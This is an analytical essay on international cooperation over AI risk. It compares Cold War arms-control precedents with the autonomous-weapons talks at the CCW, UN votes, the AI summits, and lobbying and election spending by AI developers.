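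The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate more. At the height of the crisis, the American government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline", which was working by the end of August. That summer they also settled the terms of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks of talks in Moscow. The treaty, which took effect in October 1963, prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

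The Cuban Missile Crisis taught John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev how close they had come to war. They also made a test ban easier to agree on by leaving out underground tests. Talks had been stuck for years on how many inspections each side would allow to tell those tests from earthquakes. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned only the other kinds of tests, most of which each country could detect from outside the other's territory. Because underground tests were still allowed, both countries carried out hundreds more of them.

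A closer precedent for an AI incident channel came from the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union admitted an accident only two days later, after radiation had set off alarms in Sweden. By 26 September, five months after the explosion and still during the Cold War, states had adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

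Cooperation on the International Space Station survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The head of Russia's space agency made threats about the station's future, but in July the American and Russian agencies agreed to carry each other's crew members, and in 2023 Russia committed to stay until 2028. Both countries had people on board, and neither could easily run the station alone because it was built to rely mostly on Russian engines to stay in orbit and mostly on American equipment for power.

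Cooperation on other space projects broke down. In March 2022 the European Space Agency suspended ExoMars, a mission to put a rover on Mars using a Russian rocket and landing platform, and it later ended the partnership. Europe depended on Russia for this mission too, but ending the partnership delayed the mission by about six years without putting anyone in danger.

### What the survivors have in common

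| Case | Can each side check without the other's permission? | Immediate loss from stopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban after the Cuban crisis | Yes, for the tests it covers | Small | New treaty |
| SALT II after Afghanistan | Mostly | Small | Unratified, but limits largely kept until 1986 |
| New START after Ukraine | Missiles yes, warheads no | Small | Inspections ended; limits roughly kept until expiry |
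| Space station after Ukraine | Crews work side by side | Severe for both | Continued |
| ExoMars after Ukraine | Engineers work side by side | Years of delay | Ended |
| US–China channels in 2022 | Little to check | Small | Stopped; main ones reopened within about 17 months |
| US–China nuclear talks in 2024 | Little to check | Small | Stopped |

Verification from outside seems to protect limits even when relations deteriorate. SALT II and the test ban did not require either side to admit inspectors, so a quarrel could not stop them from checking compliance, but New START's inspections ended as soon as Russia refused them. For AI, outside verification is harder. A satellite can find a very large data centre but can't see what its owner is training there, and any check that needs access to the machines depends on relations staying tolerable.

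The comparison between the space station and ExoMars suggests that mutual dependence protects cooperation only if stopping would soon hurt both sides. Trade makes the United States and China depend heavily on each other, but it protects little cooperation because either government can threaten to interrupt it. It's hard to think of an AI safety arrangement whose loss would hurt both governments within a week. A communication channel that had already provided useful warning of a serious incident might come closest.

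Technical channels below the political level have a mixed record. American and Soviet naval officers kept meeting through most of the later Cold War under a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, and missile launch notifications under a 1988 agreement continued after Russia suspended New START. China, however, closed channels of this kind in 2022. Specialists can keep working together if their leaders regard the work as routine, but work that leaders regard as a favour to the other side is an obvious thing to withdraw.

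The subject of the crisis may matter as much as any of these. Cuba and Chernobyl made governments fear the danger they then cooperated to reduce, whereas Afghanistan, Ukraine and Taiwan gave them reasons to punish each other. If AI follows this pattern, a frightening AI accident could lead the United States and China to cooperate, while a clash over Taiwan would make them less willing to. The analogy is weaker if one side believes the other caused the accident on purpose, and waiting for an accident to prompt cooperation is dangerous in any case.

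### Famous cases and forgotten ones

Historians write far more about agreements that break down or are dramatically rescued in a crisis than about agreements that simply continue through one. Suppose 100 agreements go through crises, and 20 break and 80 survive. If historians write about 80% of the broken ones and 10% of the survivors, readers will find 16 failures and 8 successes. They might conclude that crises destroy two-thirds of agreements, when the true share is one-fifth.

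A fairer method would list every agreement and negotiation under way just before a crisis and count how many were still going a year later. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the survivors included the hotline, the Partial Test Ban, the ABM Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agreement on incidents at sea. Ratification of SALT II stopped, as did talks on anti-satellite weapons and several scientific exchanges. In this rough count, the agreements already in force mostly held, while most of the losses were arrangements that governments were still negotiating or could let lapse.

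That count is also biased, because governments are more willing to sign agreements that require little of them, and these are also the easiest to keep in a crisis. The hotline, for example, did not require either side to give up any weapons. A handful of cases, nearly all involving the same three powers, is also too few to separate the effects of verification, dependence and the subject of the crisis, which often occur together. But if negotiations are generally more fragile than agreements in force, almost all US–China cooperation on AI is in the more fragile group, because it still consists of talks.

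## Negotiating records: consensus forums and weak agreements

Even when states get along well enough to negotiate, a forum's decision rules can limit what the talks produce. Many arms control bodies decide by consensus, which gives every participant a veto. Outsiders can follow how a text changes through published drafts, votes and statements, but they learn less about why a government objected, because diplomats settle most of the hard points in private.

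### Why a veto weakens a text

Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist who studied how states managed fishing in the north-east Atlantic, proposed a "law of the least ambitious program" in 1980. If a measure needs the agreement of every important party, and the parties judge it only on its own merits, it can be no stronger than the least enthusiastic of them will accept. A reluctant state may accept a stronger measure, however, if others offer it money, technology or a concession in different talks.

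Suppose agreements run from 0 (no new rules) to 100 (a complete ban), and each state prefers whichever option is closer to its own ideal. A state whose ideal is 10 will accept anything up to 20, because 20 is no further from 10 than 0 is. Under consensus, the states can then agree on at most 20, even if all the others want 80. A state that thinks existing law is enough has an ideal of 0 and will block any new rule. Giving another state a veto can lower this limit but never raise it.

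Drafters also don't know exactly what each state will accept. If each of 100 states independently has a 95% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An even chance of consensus requires a 99.3% chance of acceptance from each state, and a 90% chance of consensus requires 99.9%. Drafters therefore remove anything a state might object to until acceptance is nearly certain. If two-thirds of the states were enough, a text that each had a 75% chance of accepting would pass about 97% of the time.

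The assumption of independence makes consensus look harder than it is. States follow their allies, and if the 100 states formed ten blocs that each decided as one, the chance of consensus would rise from 0.6% to 60%. Few governments like being the only objector. But in the talks on autonomous weapons, the main objections came from the same few governments year after year, so the drafters mostly had to find terms those governments would accept.

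### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. States can add protocols on particular weapons to the treaty, and last did so in 2003. Informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 led to a standing Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

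The group's reports shrank as sessions went on. *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, published by Reaching Critical Will, reports that in 2019 both governments objected to naming human control as a critical issue for discussion. Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation and wants a ban. Its *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7* records that the final text that year still mentioned bias in data but no longer warned that it could amplify racial and gender bias. A list of legal, technical and military questions for later work also disappeared from the draft.

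Supporters of a treaty had detailed proposals. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) includes a complete draft protocol from fourteen sponsors, most of them Latin American. The parties never gave the group a mandate to negotiate it, and the wording of the mandates they did give changed slowly:

| Year | The group's task | Legal status of the result |
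|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Elaborate "possible measures" | Not mentioned |
| 2023 | Formulate "elements of an instrument" | Left open |
| 2026 | Elaborate "an instrument" | Left open |

The 2021 wording comes from the GGE on LAWS (2022) and the 2023 wording from the CCW (2025). The Dutch mission in Geneva called the 2023 mandate "a carefully crafted formula" (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so both sides could accept the word without settling their disagreement.

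By 2025, 42 states considered the experts' draft good enough to start negotiating, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The parties' annual meeting that year lasted 31 minutes. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, Austria warned that adopting a poor definition just to reach consensus could damage the subject for decades, and the United States replied that the group could have both quality and consensus. One dispute was over the word "lethal", which would exclude some autonomous weapons from the rules.

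The GGE on LAWS kept revising its draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), on the understanding that nothing had reached consensus until everything had, so any state could reopen a provisionally agreed paragraph at the end. Reuters reported that in March 2026 the draft still proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control". Russia and the United States said the existing laws of war were sufficient. Other states replied that those laws put duties on states and people, not on machines, and might leave nobody accountable for what a machine did, a version of the problem of many hands.

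The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting (UN transcript, 2026). Later that month the Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had forced several safeguards out of the text. One was a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI (IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, 2026). The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks (NV, *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement*, 2026).

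Governments disagreed even about what the remaining text meant. In another UN transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the report's references to human control created no new legal standard, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty.

### One week in Geneva

The Review Conference of 16–21 November 2026 had to decide what to do next. Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador, proposed that states negotiate a protocol and finish a draft by 2028, with fifteen days of talks each year. Seven countries had wanted a draft a year earlier, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

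The conference lost time before it reached the proposal. Diplomats had expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). Russia objected on the Monday and blocked the agenda. The states never formally adopted an agenda and met informally all week, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official cited in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

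Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced the changes to the proposal over the last days:

| Time | The task under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | The same, with every operative part in brackets to mark disagreement |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
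| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument, by consensus |

Løvold supports a treaty, and parts of this account come from delegates' remarks in the corridors. According to those remarks, Russia's head of delegation said that Moscow had not given permission to accept any negotiations. If so, Russia's ideal was close to 0 on the scale above, and the majority's concessions could not have secured a real mandate. The concessions led to an agreement only after the words that gave it content had been removed.

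The influence of the United States is harder to judge, because the record doesn't show whether it would have blocked a treaty mandate alone. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the softer outcome to Russia in its summary, while CNA's article of the same title (2026) names both countries. The United States argued for voluntary norms, but the last deletions addressed Russian objections. Under a consensus rule, one open objector can block agreement, so other opponents can keep quiet and avoid the blame.

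The conference gave the experts a more definite task than they had in 2021, and it removed no protection that people had relied on, since no treaty on autonomous weapons existed. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports both reactions and cites a campaigners' count of 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The conference made progress, but much less than most participants seem to have wanted.

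### The same subject under majority voting

The UN General Assembly passes resolutions by vote, so Russia and the United States can't block them. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each text before the full Assembly does.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
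| Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The figures come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024), the UN's press service, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) and Løvold. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no in 2024, but the United States and Israel had joined them by October 2026.

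American policy on military AI in general moved the same way. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States supported a resolution on it in 2024 and opposed a similar one in 2025, saying it risked leading to "a global governance regime". The consensus rule was the same in both years, so it can't explain why American resistance grew.

The majority's own texts were also fairly weak, and Assembly resolutions don't bind states in any case. The 2024 resolution created a new forum for discussion, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), but Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained that it did not launch negotiations. In 2025 the First Committee asked the CCW to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states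 support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Only the 2026 text urged the CCW to start negotiating. The sponsors could have passed something stronger with fewer votes, but they probably valued a large majority and still hoped to win over the military powers.

A 2025 vote on AI in nuclear command systems shows the limits of majority votes more clearly. The Assembly approved the resolution by 118 votes to 9, and the UN lists France, Israel and Russia among the opponents. The United States had also voted no in committee. States without nuclear weapons could easily outvote those that have them, but only the nuclear-armed states could put the resolution into effect.

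### Four AI summits

A government that dislikes an AI summit's declaration can decline to sign it. But the hosts want important governments to sign, so a reluctant power still has influence over the draft.

| Summit | Signatories | Notable absences | What it says on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None among the main AI powers | Warns of possible catastrophic harm |
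| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | China | Plans shared thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | United States, United Kingdom | Refers briefly to the earlier summits |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90, including organisations | None among the main AI powers | No warning of catastrophe and no thresholds |

In the Bletchley Declaration, the United States and China both accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. But they promised only to study the risks together and to develop policies for them.

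Governments came closest to setting a rule at the Seoul summit. Ministers said they would define, before the next summit, the point at which a model's risks would be severe without further safeguards, such as when it helps people make chemical or biological weapons or evades human oversight. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign. Companies separately promised to publish safety frameworks.

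The Paris statement contained no thresholds. It concentrated on access to AI, work, and energy use, and mentioned the safety commitments from earlier summits only in passing. US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The British government declined to sign for nearly the opposite reason, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. Weakening the statement might have persuaded the United States to sign, but it would have given Britain another reason to refuse.

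Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. It emphasised development, skills and wider access to computing power, and treated safety mainly as a matter of security, trust and voluntary measures by industry. At the same summit Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration evidently contained little that conflicted with that position.

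The declarations gained signatures and said less about catastrophic risk, as Underdal's law predicts, but we can't establish the cause from four summits with different hosts. France wanted investment, and India spoke for many countries that worry more about being left out of AI than about losing control of it. The American government changed between Seoul and Paris. A summit can also drop a subject because another body has taken it up. The Seoul thresholds are the clearest loss, since ministers had set themselves a task with a deadline and the next declaration didn't mention it.

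The summits also achieved more than their declarations suggest, through steps that didn't require every participant to agree on a rule. The Bletchley summit started a continuing international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain and the United States announced their testing institutes around the same time, and the Seoul summit led to the network that connects such institutes.

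### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Consensus was possible partly because neither body can tell a state what to do. Both deal only with non-military uses. The panel summarises evidence but does not prescribe policies, and the co-chairs of each dialogue summarise it, so governments do not have to negotiate commitments.

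American support did not last. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States opposed the appointments and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Only Paraguay joined it, and the appointments passed by 117 votes to 2. The panel had its preliminary report out by July, but under a consensus rule it might never have begun work.

Majority voting worked better here than it would for a treaty because a scientific panel can be useful without the consent of every major power. American opposition will still weaken the panel if companies and officials in the United States decline to share what they know, since many frontier developers are based there.

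### What consensus is good for

The CCW's main advantage is its membership. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to it, and rules on autonomous weapons that bound none of them would miss many of the most advanced arsenals. A state that has agreed to a text also can't say later that others imposed it, which gives even a weak agreement some authority. But Turkey's statement about the experts' report shows that a government can join a consensus while denying that it has agreed to anything new.

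Weak agreements sometimes grow. UN talks on cybersecurity ended in 2025 with a text that Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* calls "watered-down", but it set up a permanent body. Digital Watch noted in its coverage of the final session that Arab states joined the consensus although the drafters had cut the sections on international law, and that the United States accepted the report while dissociating itself from some paragraphs. Dissociation lets a state record its objection without using its veto, but it works only if the state prefers the agreement to having none.

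Consensus rules can also help states that want stricter limits block a weak agreement. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China supported a CCW protocol that would have allowed many cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. About fifty states blocked it because most of them had already accepted a stricter ban elsewhere.

### Ways around the veto

That stricter ban came from states that had given up on the CCW. After the CCW failed in 2006 to agree on a mandate to negotiate about cluster munitions, Norway invited willing governments to separate talks, and 107 states adopted a convention in Dublin in May 2008. Canada had announced a similar plan for anti-personnel landmines in October 1996, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty fourteen months later. Both processes had a clear goal and a deadline, and no opponent could block either one.

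The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The landmine ban still influenced some countries that hadn't joined, and the United States made almost no use of such mines for decades, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, five members that border Russia have withdrawn from the ban: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland.

A strong treaty without the major powers can do more good than a weak one that includes them, if its members account for enough of the problem. Suppose a consensus text would reduce a harmful use of a weapon by 10% everywhere, and a strict treaty would reduce it by 80% among its members only. The strict treaty does more good if its members account for more than one-eighth of that use. A strict treaty was a reasonable choice for landmines, which many armies owned and could do without. It is a worse choice for frontier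 AI, because a treaty without the United States and China would leave out most frontier developers, and a single unrestrained developer might cause a catastrophe.

States can also move a blocked text to the General Assembly. Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a consensus conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, and the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3 within days. China joined in 2020, but Russia never signed and the United States never ratified. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons passed by 122 votes to 1, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

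A small club has fewer possible vetoes. With the same 95% acceptance rate as before, five states would all agree 77% of the time. A club can also reserve benefits for its members, such as access to chips or to one another's markets, so that Underdal's condition that states judge a measure only on its merits no longer holds. But a club for frontier AI has to include at least the United States and China, and talks between them are easy to interrupt.

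Rauf told Deen that governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons are increasingly willing to negotiate outside the CCW. Rauf expects that whether they do will depend on what the experts produce in 2027 and 2028, but Løvold thinks these governments have waited long enough.

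## Interviews, lobbying records and election spending: capture by developers

In a consensus forum, a reluctant government can block a rule openly. Companies have no vote there or in a legislature, so they have to influence the people who do. Some of that influence is useful, because developers know things about their models that officials need to know. Influence becomes regulatory capture only when it results in a policy against the public interest, which is hard to prove.

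### How industries get their way

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group often beats a much larger one. Suppose a testing rule would cost five AI developers $100 million each and save 100 million people $10 each. The rule is worth having because it saves $1 billion and costs $500 million. But a developer could spend $50 million to defeat it and still save $50 million, while an afternoon spent writing to a legislator is probably worth more than $10 to a member of the public. People who don't write also get their $10 if enough others do. Because defeating the rule has concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, the developers lobby against it and most of the public stays out.

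Olson's argument suggests that rules will be too weak. George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry may also want regulation, because a government can keep its competitors out. He wrote that regulation of an industry is as a rule "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start up since its creation in 1938. The Board controlled the established airlines' fares and routes, but it also protected them from new rivals.

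In AI, Stigler's kind of capture might produce a licence that only the largest developers can afford. The opposite kind, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls "corrosive capture", might produce an exemption, a delay, or an audit requirement with no standards for auditors. A company can pursue both at once by supporting a rule that its rivals can't meet and asking for an exception for itself. Pressure can also come from outside the regulated companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because AI companies, or the professions that AI threatens to replace, might capture it.

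Carpenter and the historian David Moss, who edited a 2014 book on preventing capture, thought that scholars were too quick to allege it. Companies might like a rule that serves the public, so their approval alone doesn't prove capture. Carpenter and Moss wanted the accuser to show what the public interest required, that policy had moved away from it toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry had intended and caused the shift.

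*Law Proofing the Future* describes capture as especially likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI fits that description well, but a high risk of capture is not evidence that it has happened.

### Seventeen interviews

Most lobbying happens in private, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who might have seen it. They held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with present and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They counted both kinds of capture.

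These were the channels of influence that came up most often:

| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling policymakers that regulation would lose an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding researchers who also need the industry's computers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding what is in a model's training data |
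| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to a fashionable chief executive |
| Media capture | 7 | — |

Companies can set the agenda simply by choosing what to argue about. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics, where the other side has all the numbers even if the official is right about the policy.

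The interviewees disagreed about the revolving door, meaning the movement of staff between government and industry. One described how a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left for Microsoft. At the first of Schumer's AI forums, Microsoft was the only company with two representatives. Others did not consider the revolving door a major problem yet, but some expected it to become one once there were rules to interpret.

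Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. They were much more concerned about weak rules, or none, than about Stigler's kind of capture. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One thought developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses and so weren't trying to keep rivals out. That reason is out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion by September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Another said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars, which is still a reasonable point about frontier models.

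The former staffer described a motive between the two. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it has nothing new to pay for and its competitors have to catch up.

The counts in the table are rough. The researchers showed each interviewee a list of channels and asked which mattered most, so the answers partly reflect the list. They also chose interviewees for their expertise and availability, not at random. Interviewees would rarely mention a channel that works well in secret. The judgment that policy was not captured dates from early 2024, when the United States had little AI policy that could be captured.

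Lobbying records are more systematic than interviews but are even weaker evidence of results. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. This fits Olson's account of which groups organise. But the lobbyists may have wanted different things, and some presumably failed.

### News reports and public comments

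In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to map the AI industry's methods of capture using news coverage. They drew on earlier research and media reports to list 27 patterns of what they call corporate capture, in which public bodies come to serve corporations rather than people. They looked for these patterns in 100 news articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and found 249 instances. The most common involved narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, or "elusion of law", which covers violations and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

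That is about 2.5 instances per article, but it doesn't measure how often capture happens. Birhane and colleagues picked events where companies had a lot to gain from lobbying, and reporters are more likely to write about a company pressuring officials than about one filling in a form. Several articles may also describe the same incident. Calculating a rate would also require a count of the times companies could have tried to influence policy and didn't, or tried and failed, and news stories don't provide that count.

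Many of the instances would also not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. An executive who tells a newspaper that regulation stifles innovation is trying to influence policy, but may not succeed and may be right about a particular rule. A company that interprets copyright law in its own favour may be breaking the law without influencing any policymaker. The study is more useful as a catalogue of methods to look for than as a measure of how often they work.

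US agencies often invite written comments before they make rules, and these comments leave a full public record. Critics fear that companies use them to flood officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal rule proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies can control what regulators know through public comments alone.

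That is good news about information overload, but this channel seems relatively unimportant, since only one of the 17 interviewees in Wei's study mentioned it. Citations also aren't the same as influence. Tran and colleagues review earlier work in which well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules, so companies may be able to persuade officials without many citations.

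### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act went through several public drafts, so what companies asked for can be compared with what they got. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated uses of AI and set no separate duties for general-purpose models. In June 2023, after ChatGPT had made such models famous, the European Parliament voted to require all developers of foundation models (models that other products are built on) to assess and reduce foreseeable risks.

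Companies lobbied hard against this. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said that industry had tried to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing-power threshold above which a model would count as advanced. Another reported that 77% of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Two interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had been critical of technology companies. He co-founded the French developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it.

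In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules, but the agreement reached in December put binding duties on developers of all general-purpose models, mostly about documentation and copyright. It required risk assessment only for the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. Open-source models below that level got a partial exemption.

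Whether the industry won depends on which draft the final law is compared with. Developers ended up with duties that were not in the Commission's proposal, but most of them escaped the heaviest duty in the Parliament's text.

The companies' intentions are clear enough, and policy moved in their direction after June 2023. It is harder to say what the public interest required. If the main worry is catastrophe, it may be sensible to concentrate on the most capable models and leave small developers alone. It is also hard to tell how much the lobbying changed. France wanted a national AI champion for its own reasons, and might have taken the same position even if Mistral had never asked. Both problems also make the Act's later delay hard to judge.

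This looks like partial success for the industry, and possibly partial capture. Even with good access and a former minister on their side, companies failed to keep general-purpose models out of the Act.

### The 2026 midterms

American elections offer a more direct test of what AI money can achieve, because the spending is on record and each race has a winner. Most of the AI money goes through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter limits on election money, counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and related groups before the November 2026 midterms. It says that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for.

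The money came from two opposed networks, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network on condition that the money not go to elections, and Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

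Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Together, this was nearly 30% of what the AI super PACs spent on 68 congressional races. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

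Leading the Future's target lost, which it could call a win. But if it aimed to show politicians that supporting AI rules would end their careers, the result was unclear evidence at best, because the other side had outspent it by almost two to one and Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

The networks became more cautious after that. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest amount spent on such a race was $4.8 million, from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan cites a tally of the closest races, in which most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October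 that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

Super PACs can make their record look better than this by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives an example from the cryptocurrency industry, which AI donors have copied. The industry's main network advertised a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its money went to candidates who lost.

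The results count against the claim that the industry can get the Congress it wants by spending on elections, but they don't show that its money had no effect on votes. Republicans did badly that November, so many of these candidates might have lost by more without the help, or by less without the association with data centres. Only a few contested races had much AI money. The two networks were also spending against each other, so it is hard to tell what either could have done alone. Olson's model treats an industry as a group with one shared interest, but the frontier developers didn't share an interest on regulation.

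Money can also influence policy in ways that election results don't show. A legislator who drops a bill for fear of an $8 million advertising campaign leaves no record in the spending data. White thinks that much of the crypto super PACs' influence in Congress came from this fear, and that the super PACs' defeats have weakened it. The Campaign Legal Center argues that AI companies had already gained influence through gifts to Trump's inauguration. In the 2024 interviews, only four of the experts called donations and gifts an important channel of influence, while 15 mentioned agenda-setting, which doesn't depend on who wins a race like the one in South Carolina.

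### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's charge

On 30 November 2026 a frontier developer asked for more regulation, though the suspicion so far has mostly been that developers want too little. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that develop their own successors, and a way to pace frontier development as a whole. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the proposals include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next one, and government power to block training or releases. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development, arguing that a halt is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first.

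David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that "big labs can absorb" its fixed costs, while companies making small custom models could not. This is Stigler's argument applied to AI. Sacks was already sceptical of the case for regulation, but that doesn't make his point about costs wrong. In September he had said that worry about AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

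The point about costs depends heavily on who has to comply. Suppose audits and evaluators cost $25 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $25 billion, 5% for one that takes in $500 million, and more than the entire revenue of a startup that takes in $20 million. If the law exempts companies with revenue under $500 million, the startup pays nothing and the heaviest burden falls on mid-sized challengers. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, notes that some bills contain this exemption, but that startups deny it spares them. An exemption also has a drawback because, as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify.

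The waiting period works differently because it delays developers as well as costing them money. If every developer has to wait, a challenger can't catch up with the leader by moving faster, but if only the most advanced developer has to wait, it loses part of its lead. A leading company trying to protect its position would therefore prefer a rule that applies to everyone. So might someone who cared only about safety, since an exempt rival could soon become just as dangerous.

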